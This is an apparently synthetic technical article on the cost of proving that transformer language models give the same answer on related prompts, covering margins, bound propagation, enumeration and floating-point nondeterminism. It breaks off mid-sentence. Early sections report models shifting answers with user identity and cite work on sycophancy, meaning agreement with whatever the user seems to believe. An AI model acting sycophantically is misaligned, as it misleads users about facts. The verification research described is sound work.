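# The computational cost of proving that a transformer language model gives the same answer on two related prompts

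## What has to be proved: the same answer on two related prompts

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text prompt, cut into units called tokens, and gives a score to every token that could come next. Neural network verification is the field that tries to prove statements about such a network for a whole set of inputs at once, where ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. One such statement is that the model answers alike on two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Take this prompt, which has 20 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one:

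> I am a nurse. Is the boiling point of water lower on a mountain than at sea level?

The model has to reply Yes or No. The right reply is Yes, and it stays Yes if the fourth token changes from "nurse" to "plumber" or "teacher". A proof of invariance has to show that the model's reply also stays the same for every profession on some list.

Real models do not reliably behave this way. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put yes-or-no questions about medicine, law, politics and other subjects to two open models with 70 and 32 billion parameters. Each question followed a recorded conversation with a real user whose demographics were known. In some subjects, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" shifted significantly with the user's gender or ethnicity on more than half of the questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust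 Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, had the user state an identity ("I am ...") and found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark of factual questions differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Neither result measures how many replies changed. A shift in probability may not change the reply, and a gap in accuracy understates the changes because replies that become correct offset replies that become incorrect.

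Training can reduce the problem. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an irrelevant cue added, to make them respond the same way to both. After this training, such cues changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to test questions less often. But a model can score well on a test and still give different answers on a pair of prompts that nobody tried, and a proof has to rule out any such pair.

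Somebody also has to decide which differences between the prompts are irrelevant, and no verifier can do that. The decision is easy for a question about the boiling point of water, but not for every question. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, appended "For reference, I am a ..." to work-related questions and varied only the profession. A profession that fitted the question raised an internal score of the user's expertise in nearly all cases. They regard this as proper behaviour, because a nurse who asks about dosages may well deserve a more technical reply than a plumber. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, had three annotators judge whether the asker's occupation and other attributes mattered to a question, and kept the 422 questions on which all three agreed. The attributes still shifted the stated reasoning of all four models tested.

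### The property, and two kinds of pair

Write ans(x) for the answer to which the model gives the highest score on prompt x. Let R be a relation, that is, a collection of pairs of prompts on which the answers ought to agree. Two-run invariance is the statement

for all pairs (x, x′) in R: ans(x) = ans(x′).

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives nearly the same formula as a specification of fairness. If a network uses features such as salary, age and gender to decide on loans, any two applicants with the same non-sensitive features must get the same decision. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a more general form for language models, in which a relation between the inputs implies some relation between the outputs, and equality of answers is one case. A model can fail to give equal answers through sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems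 to believe.

Computer scientists call a statement like this a hyperproperty because it relates several runs of a program, and specifically a 2-safety property because it relates two. A single run cannot violate it. If the model answers No to the nurse, it has made a mistake, but it violates invariance only if it answers Yes to someone else. A model that answers No to everyone is invariant, so proving invariance does not prove accuracy.

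How hard the proof is depends a good deal on what may vary. In an anchored pair, one prompt is fixed and known. If the nurse's prompt above is the anchor, we run the model on it once, record its reply, and then prove that every prompt in the perturbation set (here, the same sentence with each of the other professions) gets the same reply. The remaining pairs need no separate proof, because if the plumber and teacher prompts each get the same reply as the nurse prompt, they also get the same reply as each other. This problem is known in the verification literature as local robustness, and most existing tools address it.

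In a free pair, both prompts vary together. An example is the claim that a nurse and a plumber get the same answer to any 15-token question. There is no single reference reply, because the right answer is Yes for some questions and No for others. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that local robustness has one variable input, while global robustness has two. The usual way to handle two variable inputs is self-composition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes this as duplicating the network's graph and reasoning about the two copies as one.

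### What the model computes

The first step turns tokens into vectors. Token tᵢ at position i becomes

hᵢ = E(tᵢ) + P(i),

where E looks up a learned vector for the token, its embedding, and P supplies a vector for the position. (Many recent models bring in the position during attention instead, which changes nothing below.) A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

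Attention lets a position draw on other positions. An attention head multiplies each vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = Q hᵢ,  kᵢ = K hᵢ,  vᵢ = V hᵢ.

The attention score of position i for position j is the scaled inner product of a query and a key,

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the key vector. The softmax turns the scores of position i into positive weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values:

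pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ.

A layer runs several heads side by side, joins their outputs, multiplies the result by one more fixed matrix and adds it to hᵢ.

The feed-forward part treats each position on its own. In its simplest form it is

FF(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂,

where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) acts on each entry, and the layer again adds the result to h. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries and divides by their spread,

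LN(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + b,

where σ² is the variance of the entries, c a small constant, g and b learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Models differ on whether this step comes before or after the other two parts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, h₂₀ in the example, by a fixed matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits. Only two of them matter here, z(Yes) and z(No).

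Multiplication by a fixed matrix is easy to reason about when h is uncertain. The attention score is harder because it multiplies the query by the key, and both depend on the prompt. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verification method for transformers, identifies products and quotients of two uncertain quantities as a difficulty that plain feed-forward networks do not have.

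### What the two runs share

Models that generate text use causal attention, in which position i attends only to positions 1 to i. Bollig defines this masked form by giving each position only the part of the sequence that ends with it. If two prompts first differ at position t, all activations before t are identical in both runs, at every layer. This is because the embeddings before t are the same, and if the vectors before t agree at one layer, they also agree at the next. Attention at those positions uses nothing from t onwards, and the other steps work on one position at a time.

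In the example, t is 4, so the runs share the first three positions and may differ at the other 17. If the question comes first ("Is the boiling point of water lower on a mountain than at sea level? I am a nurse."), the profession moves to position 19. This order means the same to a reader but leaves far less to prove, because the runs share the first 18 positions and can differ only at the last two.

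For an anchored pair, the shared activations are also known numbers, which can be computed by running the model once. The attention score between a changed query and an unchanged key is then linear in the query, because the key is constant. Sharing helps less for a free pair. If the question varies, the activations at its positions are known to be equal in the two runs, but their values are unknown.

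Encoder models such as BERT lack this property when every position can attend to every other, because a change at position 4 then reaches position 1 within one layer. This matters for reading the literature because *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) follows Shi and colleagues in covering only encoders that classify sentences.

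### Margins

The margin of an answer is the amount by which its logit exceeds that of a competitor. For the example, let

m(x) = z(Yes) − z(No).

The reply is Yes when m(x) is positive and No when it is negative. The proof doesn't need to compute probabilities, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits. With more than two possible answers, the chosen one needs a positive margin over each of the others, so Liu and colleagues state the property as a condition on the smallest of these margins.

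Suppose the model replies Yes to the nurse. Invariance over a perturbation set S then holds if the smallest value of m(x) over all x in S is above zero. Finding that minimum exactly usually takes too much computation, but a provable lower bound L can be used instead. If L is positive, every margin in the set is too, and no profession on the list can change the answer.

Suppose the nurse's prompt has logits 4.0 for Yes and 1.5 for No, a margin of 2.5. A verifier might find that over all the professions z(Yes) never falls below 2.8 and z(No) never rises above 3.0. Subtracting gives L = −0.2, which doesn't prove that the answer stays Yes. But the profession that gives the lowest z(Yes) may not be the one that gives the highest z(No). Bounding the difference m(x) directly accounts for this, and might give L = 0.7 and a certificate. Shi and colleagues bound the difference directly.

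Free pairs need another argument, because the sign of the margin changes with the question. One option is to prove that the margins in the two runs never differ by more than some amount δ. The two runs must then give the same answer whenever either margin is larger than δ in absolute value. Fukuda and colleagues prove a bound of this type on how much one output of the network differs between two runs, but they do not consider which class the network chooses.

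Pairs with both margins within δ of zero remain unproved, and the model may give different answers on some of them. Athavale and colleagues point out that a classifier on continuous inputs always has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary, where a tiny change flips the class, so the unconditional property cannot hold for every pair. They therefore require agreement only when the network's confidence on one of the two inputs exceeds a threshold. With two answers, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Their argument does not carry over exactly to prompts, because the set of possible prompts is finite. But a claim about every 15-token question will surely include some for which the model's margin is close to zero, so a similar threshold seems hard to avoid for free pairs.

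### Exact, bound-based and statistical guarantees

An exact method is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, and complete, meaning that given enough time it either proves the property or finds two prompts that break it. One exact method is to run the model on every profession on a short list. Solvers for continuous sets of inputs use integer programming, logic, or branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases until each is easy to solve. Shi and colleagues note that the task is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

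Most work on transformers therefore uses bounds. The verifier replaces the set of values that the network can reach with a larger set of simpler shape, called a relaxation, and checks the margin on that set. If the margin is positive on the larger set, it is positive on the true one, so the method is sound. It is also incomplete, because a negative bound may reflect either a real change of answer or a false alarm caused by a loose relaxation. If the verifier also returns a suspect pair of inputs, running the network on both shows whether the pair is a real violation, but ruling out one pair does not prove that the property holds. Splitting into cases tightens the bounds but does not by itself make a method complete. Fukuda and colleagues split on the differences between the two runs and say that their tool is still incomplete.

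Statistical guarantees come from sampling. If 3,000 pairs drawn at random all keep their answer, then with 95% confidence fewer than one pair in 1,000 drawn from the same distribution would change it. This takes 6,000 runs, two per pair, whatever the size of the model, which is why it scales so well. But the guarantee only limits how often the answer changes across that distribution. A particular profession could flip the answer every time and still be missing from the sample. Randomised smoothing also gives a statistical guarantee. It certifies, with high probability, a model whose answers come from a vote over randomly altered copies of the input.

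### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

Bound-based methods differ mainly in the shape they use for the larger set. To see the difference in a toy network, let e be an uncertain number between −1 and 1, let w = ReLU(e), and let the margin be m = w − e/2 + 0.1. The true minimum of m is 0.1, at e = 0, so the answer never changes.

Interval bounds record a lower and an upper limit for each number, but not how the numbers depend on one another. Here w lies in [0, 1] and e/2 in [−0.5, 0.5], so the lower bound on m is 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, which is a false alarm.

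Linear bound propagation keeps two linear functions of the input for each number, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound. The line e/2 never exceeds ReLU(e), so m ≥ e/2 − e/2 + 0.1 = 0.1, which is a certificate. The line 0 is also a valid lower bound, but it gives −0.4 again.

A zonotope represents every number as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Each nonlinear step adds a new unknown, here n, to cover its error. The weight w becomes 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25n, and the terms in e cancel in the margin, leaving 0.35 + 0.25n, which is at least 0.1.

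## Counting the prompts, and proof by running them all

Some perturbation sets are small enough that a verifier can run the model on every prompt in the set, without using any of these shapes. If all the answers agree, the property holds. Whether this is practical depends mostly on the number of prompts.

### The size of common perturbation sets

Suppose m positions of a prompt may change, and each has k alternatives to the original word. Every such position then has k + 1 possible words, so the set contains

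(k + 1)ᵐ

prompts, counting the original. Eight positions with five synonyms each give 6⁸ = 1,679,616.

Work on synonym substitution usually starts from a set of this kind. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) let each word of a text change to any of its eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, if the neighbour is close enough, and require a classifier to give every resulting text the same label. Twenty words with eight neighbours each give 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, prompts. For the much longer film reviews in the IMDB dataset, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

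A limit on the number of changes shrinks the set enormously. If at most b of n positions may change, there are C(n, j) ways to choose which j positions do, and kʲ ways to fill them. The total is

Σⱼ C(n, j) kʲ, for j from 0 to b.

With 20 words, eight alternatives for each and at most three changes, there are 1 + 160 + 12,160 + 583,680 = 596,001 prompts. About 98% of them have exactly three changes, so the limit b affects the total more than anything else in the formula. Allowing a fourth change would raise the total to 20.4 million.

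The last common case is a position that may hold any token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, m free positions give Vᵐ prompts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257, so two free tokens give about 2.5 billion prompts and three give 1.3 × 10¹⁴. A claim about every 15-token question covers about 3 × 10⁷⁰ strings. Most are gibberish, but no simple rule picks out the real questions.

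### Why pairs rarely multiply the work

A set of 596,001 prompts contains about 178 billion pairs. Because equality is transitive, the verifier can check whether all the answers are exactly equal by comparing each of the others with the anchor prompt's answer. This takes 596,001 runs and 596,000 comparisons.

Transitivity also makes some properties stronger than they seem. Suppose two prompts are related only if they differ in a single word. In the set with eight positions and five synonyms per position, a chain of single-word changes connects any two prompts, so requiring the same answer for every related pair means requiring it across all 1,679,616 prompts. If the requirement applies only to pairs that include the anchor, it covers 41 prompts, including the anchor itself.

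"Within δ of each other" is not transitive. If the nurse's prompt has a margin of 2.5, the plumber's 2.1 and the teacher's 2.9, both are within 0.4 of the anchor but 0.8 from each other. For a numerical output, then, comparison with an anchor doesn't give the worst difference over all pairs. But the two prompts in a pair can be any members of the set S, so the worst pair simply combines the highest value with the lowest:

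max over x, x′ in S of (m(x) − m(x′)) = max over S of m − min over S of m.

This takes two searches, one for the maximum and one for the minimum, each involving one run of the model at a time. Enumeration can record both in a single pass. A verifier that works with bounds can subtract a lower bound on the minimum from an upper bound on the maximum.

The argument fails when the two prompts share a part that itself varies. Write each prompt as a question q and a profession a. The quantity of interest is now

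max over q of (maxₐ m(q, a) − minₐ m(q, a)),

and both terms must use the same q. Suppose margins range from −8 to 8 across questions, while on any one question the profession moves the margin by at most 0.3. Two separate searches would find their extremes on different questions and return 16, which is useless. To get near 0.3, a bound-based method has to model both runs together.

Enumeration doesn't require running the prompts in pairs. With 1,000 questions and 50 professions, the verifier runs the model once on each of the 50,000 combinations, groups the results by question and compares the answers within each group. This covers all 1,225,000 pairs. For most free pairs, there are too many questions to enumerate.

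### What the runs cost

Running the model on every prompt is an exact method. It treats the model as a black box, so it works on any architecture and any finite list of prompts, including paraphrases of different lengths.

A rough rule gives the cost. For each token, every weight in the model's matrices takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a run takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. N prompts of n tokens on a model with P parameters need about

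2 × P × n × N

operations. The rule leaves out the attention scores and weighted averages, whose cost grows with the length of the prompt. For 20 tokens they hardly count: in a model with 80 layers and vectors of length 8,192, a typical shape at 70 billion parameters, they add less than 0.1%.

Running a 70-billion-parameter model on the 596,001 prompts of 20 tokens takes 2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 20 × 596,001, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table applies the same formula to other sets of 20-token prompts, with the same model size. The times assume 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for one or two data-centre GPUs.

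| Perturbation set | Prompts | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position, 1,000 professions | 1,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 seconds |
| At most 3 changes among 20 words, 8 alternatives each | 596,001 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 56 minutes |
| 8 positions, 5 synonyms each | 1,679,616 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 hours |
| 2 free tokens, vocabulary of 50,257 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 164 days |
| 20 positions, 8 alternatives each | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10³¹ | 2 billion years |

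The runs are independent, so a hundred times the hardware finishes them in a hundredth of the time. That makes the fourth row feasible for a large company, but the fifth remains infeasible. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the number of positions that change. A deeper network doesn't make the result less precise.

### Reusing shared prefixes

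With causal attention, many of these operations are redundant, because when two runs share activations, the verifier needs to compute them only once. Later positions depend on earlier ones only through the earlier keys and values, which inference software stores in a key-value cache. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used inference program, reuses this cache across separate requests. vLLM divides each new prompt into blocks and reuses any leading block that is already in the cache.

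With perfect reuse, the model processes one token for each distinct prefix in the set. If the 20-token nurse prompt is run with 1,000 professions and the profession is at position 4, the model processes 3 + 17 × 1,000 = 17,003 tokens, compared with 20,000 without reuse. If the question comes first and the profession is at position 19, it processes 18 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,018 tokens.

For larger sets, the saving depends just as much on where the changes fall. The set with five synonyms at each of eight positions has about 2.0 million distinct prefixes if those are the last eight of the 20 positions, and 22.2 million if they are the first eight. Without reuse, the model would process 33.6 million tokens in either case. The set with up to three changes anywhere has 3.15 million distinct prefixes, compared with 11.9 million tokens without reuse, which cuts the estimate on the 70-billion-parameter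 model from 56 minutes to about 15. The model must still process at least one token per prompt in any arrangement, because its answer is computed at the final position. Chat models also insert a few fixed tokens after the user's text, which have to be processed again for every prompt.

Standard software may not achieve these savings on short prompts. *PrefixBench-H100* gives vLLM's default block size as 16 tokens. The three tokens before "nurse" don't fill a block, so vLLM would reuse nothing. With the question first, it would reuse 16 of the 18 shared tokens. A verifier would have to set a smaller block size or manage the cache itself.

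Caching helps more when the prompts share long instructions. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), 40 queries shared a prefix of about 3,000 tokens, and caching cut the average time per query by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3. On other workloads, it raised throughput by a factor of 1.74 in one test and made almost no difference where the software already processed identical prompts together in one batch.

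### Enumeration in certification papers

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used enumeration to measure their models' true robustness. The models were small convolutional networks, an older architecture without attention, which classified film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. One example allows up to three typos in the review "you 've seen them a million times ." The review has 26 letters, and each has one permitted replacement, a letter next to it on the keyboard. The formula gives 1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,952, which counts the original and the 2,951 variants they report. One variant, with "sern" for "seen", flips the prediction.

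The largest sets they enumerated for a single text were these:

| Text and type of change | Up to 1 change | Up to 2 changes | Up to 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Film reviews, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| News articles, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

For the film reviews, enumeration became infeasible at four typos or six synonyms. Huang and colleagues counted runs of the network and did not report running times. They also had to repeat the enumeration for every text in a test set, which takes much more work than certifying one prompt.

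The exact results showed that testing by attack can miss many errors. One network had been trained adversarially, meaning on altered inputs chosen to cause errors. It still classified 74.9% of the film reviews correctly when a standard attack searched for harmful typos, but enumeration showed that only 25.8% of the reviews kept the correct label under every combination of up to three typos. With synonyms, where the sets are far smaller, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%.

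Huang and colleagues proposed interval bounds as an alternative that takes only as much compute as two runs, however large the set is. On networks trained to have tight bounds, the certified rate came close to the result of enumeration. On ordinary networks, the bounds were too loose to certify most texts. Enumeration needs no special training, which is a large advantage when the model already exists.

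In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) compared enumeration with DeepT, their bound-based verifier for transformers. They estimated that enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT on long texts in which any word could change to any of its synonyms.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then ran each one on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This took about 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) operations per model and gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. They also wrote shorter proofs using their understanding of how the models work. One needed only 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Another needed 2²¹ and guaranteed 70.2%. These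 guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because the shorter proofs use approximations.

Gross and colleagues proved accuracy, but the same runs would also be enough to prove or disprove any property that compares two runs of these models. For instance, one could check that the answer never depends on the order of the four numbers by comparing stored answers, with no further runs. This is a free pair, because all four numbers vary.

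They found enumeration feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. With 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the 2²⁵ proof, adapted to the longer input, finished in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4%.

### Rounding, batch size and what the proof covers

An enumeration proves a result about the computation the verifier ran, which may differ slightly from the one used to answer users. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

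A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the best way to split them depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce different logits at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

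Rounding can change an answer only if the margin is small. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one prompt that diverge where two words are nearly tied. In one run, the model gives "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit margin of about 0.125. In the other, "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64%. Both runs used BF16, a common 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32.

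Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 configurations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. In the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero, although small differences remained on some other tests. A Yes or No answer is much less likely to be affected than a reasoning model's output, which runs to thousands of tokens and includes many near-ties between candidate tokens.

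A verifier should therefore record both the answer and the margin of every run. A shift of 0.125 changes no answers if the smallest margin in the set is 2, but if that margin is 0.05, the certificate may not hold on another server. Since 0.125 is only one observed shift, a proof about other configurations would need a proven limit on the rounding error. Gross and colleagues treat the gap between floating-point and real numbers as a separate component of their proof.

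Reusing prefixes can also change the result. In exact arithmetic a stored prefix and a recomputed one are identical, but the software may group the additions differently. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of attention over 128 positions in blocks of 32. Processed all at once, the positions fill four blocks. If 80 are in the cache and 48 are new, and the software handles the two groups separately, the cached positions take three blocks and the new ones take two.

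*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect with one request at a time, so batch size cannot influence the results. Without prefix reuse, repeated runs gave the same tokens and probabilities in all ten configurations tested. With prefix reuse, the output of a 7-billion-parameter model differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of episodes in a 16-bit format and 82.5% in a 4-bit one. An episode was a series of about ten requests in which the model used software tools, so the rate for a single short answer should be far lower. Still, a verifier that reuses prefixes checks the cached computation, and the answer may differ in close cases if the deployed server recomputes the prefixes.

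One remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab did this with new GPU routines, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman became identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new routines raised the time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in the inference program SGLang. At that point, the mode supported prefix reuse on only one of its three attention implementations.

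These modes don't always produce identical logits. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits bit by bit while varying batch size, prefix reuse and two other aspects of execution. On Llama 3.1 8B, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang gave identical logits in every comparison in three of four set-ups. On Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups produced mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues then built an engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that its logits depend only on the tokens so far, for a fixed model and configuration. Vosti is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, and the proof assumes that some parts work correctly, including the compiler that produces the GPU code. On an engine like this, one run per prompt determines the answer for every later run on the same configuration, with or without prefix reuse.

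A less demanding option is to fix the batch shape. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable size, so that most standard fast routines can still be used without other users' requests affecting the result. The verifier must then enumerate with the same padded shape as the deployed server. It could also repeat the enumeration at each batch size the server uses, with computation growing in proportion to the number of sizes. Some repeats may be unnecessary, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that certain changes in batch size leave the output exactly the same.

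In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of experts can depend on the other sequences in the batch, which is a separate problem from rounding. The answer can then depend on the batch as well as the prompt, so an enumeration covers other batches only if the server prevents this dependence. If it does, and the software and device are fixed, anyone with the same set-up can audit the certificate by rerunning some of the prompts and checking that the logits match exactly.

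## Enclosing a list of tokens in a continuous region

When so many positions can change that enumeration is infeasible, a bound-based verifier can work with embeddings instead. At each position that may change, the model receives one of k + 1 known vectors. The verifier replaces this list with a continuous region that contains all of them, and then bounds the margin over every way of choosing one point from each region. Every prompt in the set is one such choice, so a single calculation covers all the combinations. For 20 words with eight alternatives each, the verifier looks up only 180 embeddings to build the regions. (Adding the vector for the position shifts a region without changing its shape.)

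A region also contains points that are not token embeddings, and a negative margin at one of them is enough to cause a false alarm.

### Balls, boxes and convex hulls

A ball contains every vector within some distance ε of the original embedding. Verifiers for transformers usually measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, which makes the ball a cube. A box has separate limits for each coordinate j, namely the smallest and largest values among the k + 1 embeddings:

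lⱼ = minₜ e(t)ⱼ,  uⱼ = maxₜ e(t)ⱼ.

The convex hull of the token embeddings is the smallest convex region that contains them. It consists of all weighted averages of the embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, with the original word at (0, 0) and its one synonym at (1, 1). The ball needs a radius of 1 to reach the synonym. The box is the unit square, and its other two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are not tokens. The hull is just the line segment between the two words. If the margin is m = x − y + 0.5, it equals 0.5 for both words, but its lowest value over the region depends on the shape:

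| Enclosure | Points it contains | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | Square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) | −1.5 |
| Box | Square from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Hull | Segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.5 |

Only the convex hull gives a certificate. For a linear function w · h + b, the minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around e₀ is w · e₀ + b − ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|. Over a box, the minimum occurs where each coordinate hⱼ is at whichever of its limits makes wⱼhⱼ smaller. Over the hull, the minimum is the lowest value at any of the k + 1 embeddings, because the function's value at a weighted average of embeddings is the same weighted average of its values at those embeddings. The hull therefore adds no error for linear functions, and finding the minimum requires k + 1 inner products per position.

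With a nonlinear margin, even the hull can cause a false alarm. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the margin m = |x − 0.5| − 0.3, which is 0.2 for both words (x = 0 and x = 1) but −0.3 halfway between them. Tighter bounds would not help, because the margin really is negative inside the region. The verifier would have to exclude the middle of the segment.

The smallest GPT-2 model has embeddings of length 768. Two tokens that differ in every coordinate define a box with 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, corners, only two of which are tokens. Their hull is still a segment, and the hull of nine words has at most eight dimensions. The effect on the bounds is less extreme. If d is the difference between the two embeddings, w · h varies by |Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ| over the hull, where terms of opposite sign cancel, and by Σⱼ |wⱼdⱼ| over the box, where they don't. If the 768 terms have equal size and random signs,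 the range over the box is typically about √768, or 28, times the range over the hull. The range over the ball is at least double the range over the box.

Linear bound propagation can use the hull directly because it ends with a linear function of the embeddings. Interval bounds can use the hull only in the first layer, because each later layer receives separate limits for each number.

### The first certificates for word substitution

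*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* used boxes and interval bounds. Any number of words could change, each to one of up to eight neighbours, and a language model filtered out substitutions that made the text implausible. One task was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The other, SNLI, was to judge whether a first sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second, and only the second could change. The models were small. Some averaged the word vectors, and others used convolutional, recurrent (LSTM) or simple attention layers.

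The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed substitution changes the label. It also gives accuracy under attack, the share that the model labels correctly even with the most harmful substitutions a search could find. The true share of texts that the model labels correctly under every allowed substitution lies between the two.

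| Model and task | Ordinary training: certified | Ordinary training: under attack | Certified training: certified | Certified training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 0.1% | 7.9% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Averaged word vectors, SNLI | 2.3% | 40.5% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Attention, SNLI | 1.4% | 40.3% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

Certified training minimises a mix of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the worst loss within the boxes, which grow from single points to full size during training. It made the IMDB model much more robust as well as easier to verify, since at most 7.9% of reviews were safe before. But accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

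The models also include a learned layer that transforms each word vector before the verifier computes the box. Training can then arrange the vectors so that the box fits them closely. Without this layer, certified accuracy on development data never exceeded 52.2%.

Giving neighbouring words the same embedding is simpler and would make the model invariant to swapping them, but neighbours of neighbours would then have to share that embedding too. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* found that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up with the same embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

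Huang and colleagues also trained their convolutional networks for certification. Enumeration showed that the trained network kept the correct label on 73.1% of film reviews under every combination of up to three typos, compared with 10.3% for an ordinary network. This training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 79.8% to 74.2%. Huang and colleagues suspected that bounds on ordinary networks were loose because a word and its substitutes can lie far apart in embedding space. They tested this with word vectors that others had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. Interval bounds then certified up to 33.2% more texts, even without certified training.

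Certificates obtained through certified training apply only to the retrained model, and not to the one it replaces.

### Limiting the number of changed words

A separate box at each position lets every word change at once, even if the property allows only three changes. Huang and colleagues therefore built one region for the whole sentence. Let x₀ be the embeddings of the original sentence, joined into one long vector, and let dᵢ be the change that a single substitution makes to it. For at most b changes, their region is the convex hull of x₀ and all the points x₀ + b dᵢ. It contains every allowed sentence. With b = 3, for instance,

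x₀ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓(x₀ + 3d₁) + ⅓(x₀ + 3d₂) + ⅓(x₀ + 3d₃).

The drawback is that the corners lie b times as far from the original as the real substitutes do.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, apply the limit at the last step instead. Linear bound propagation gives a lower bound on the margin of the form c + Σᵢ wᵢ · e(tᵢ), with one term per position. They minimise it over all sentences with at most b changes by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller problems. Let g(i, j) be the lowest possible value of c plus the first i terms when j of the first i words have changed. Then

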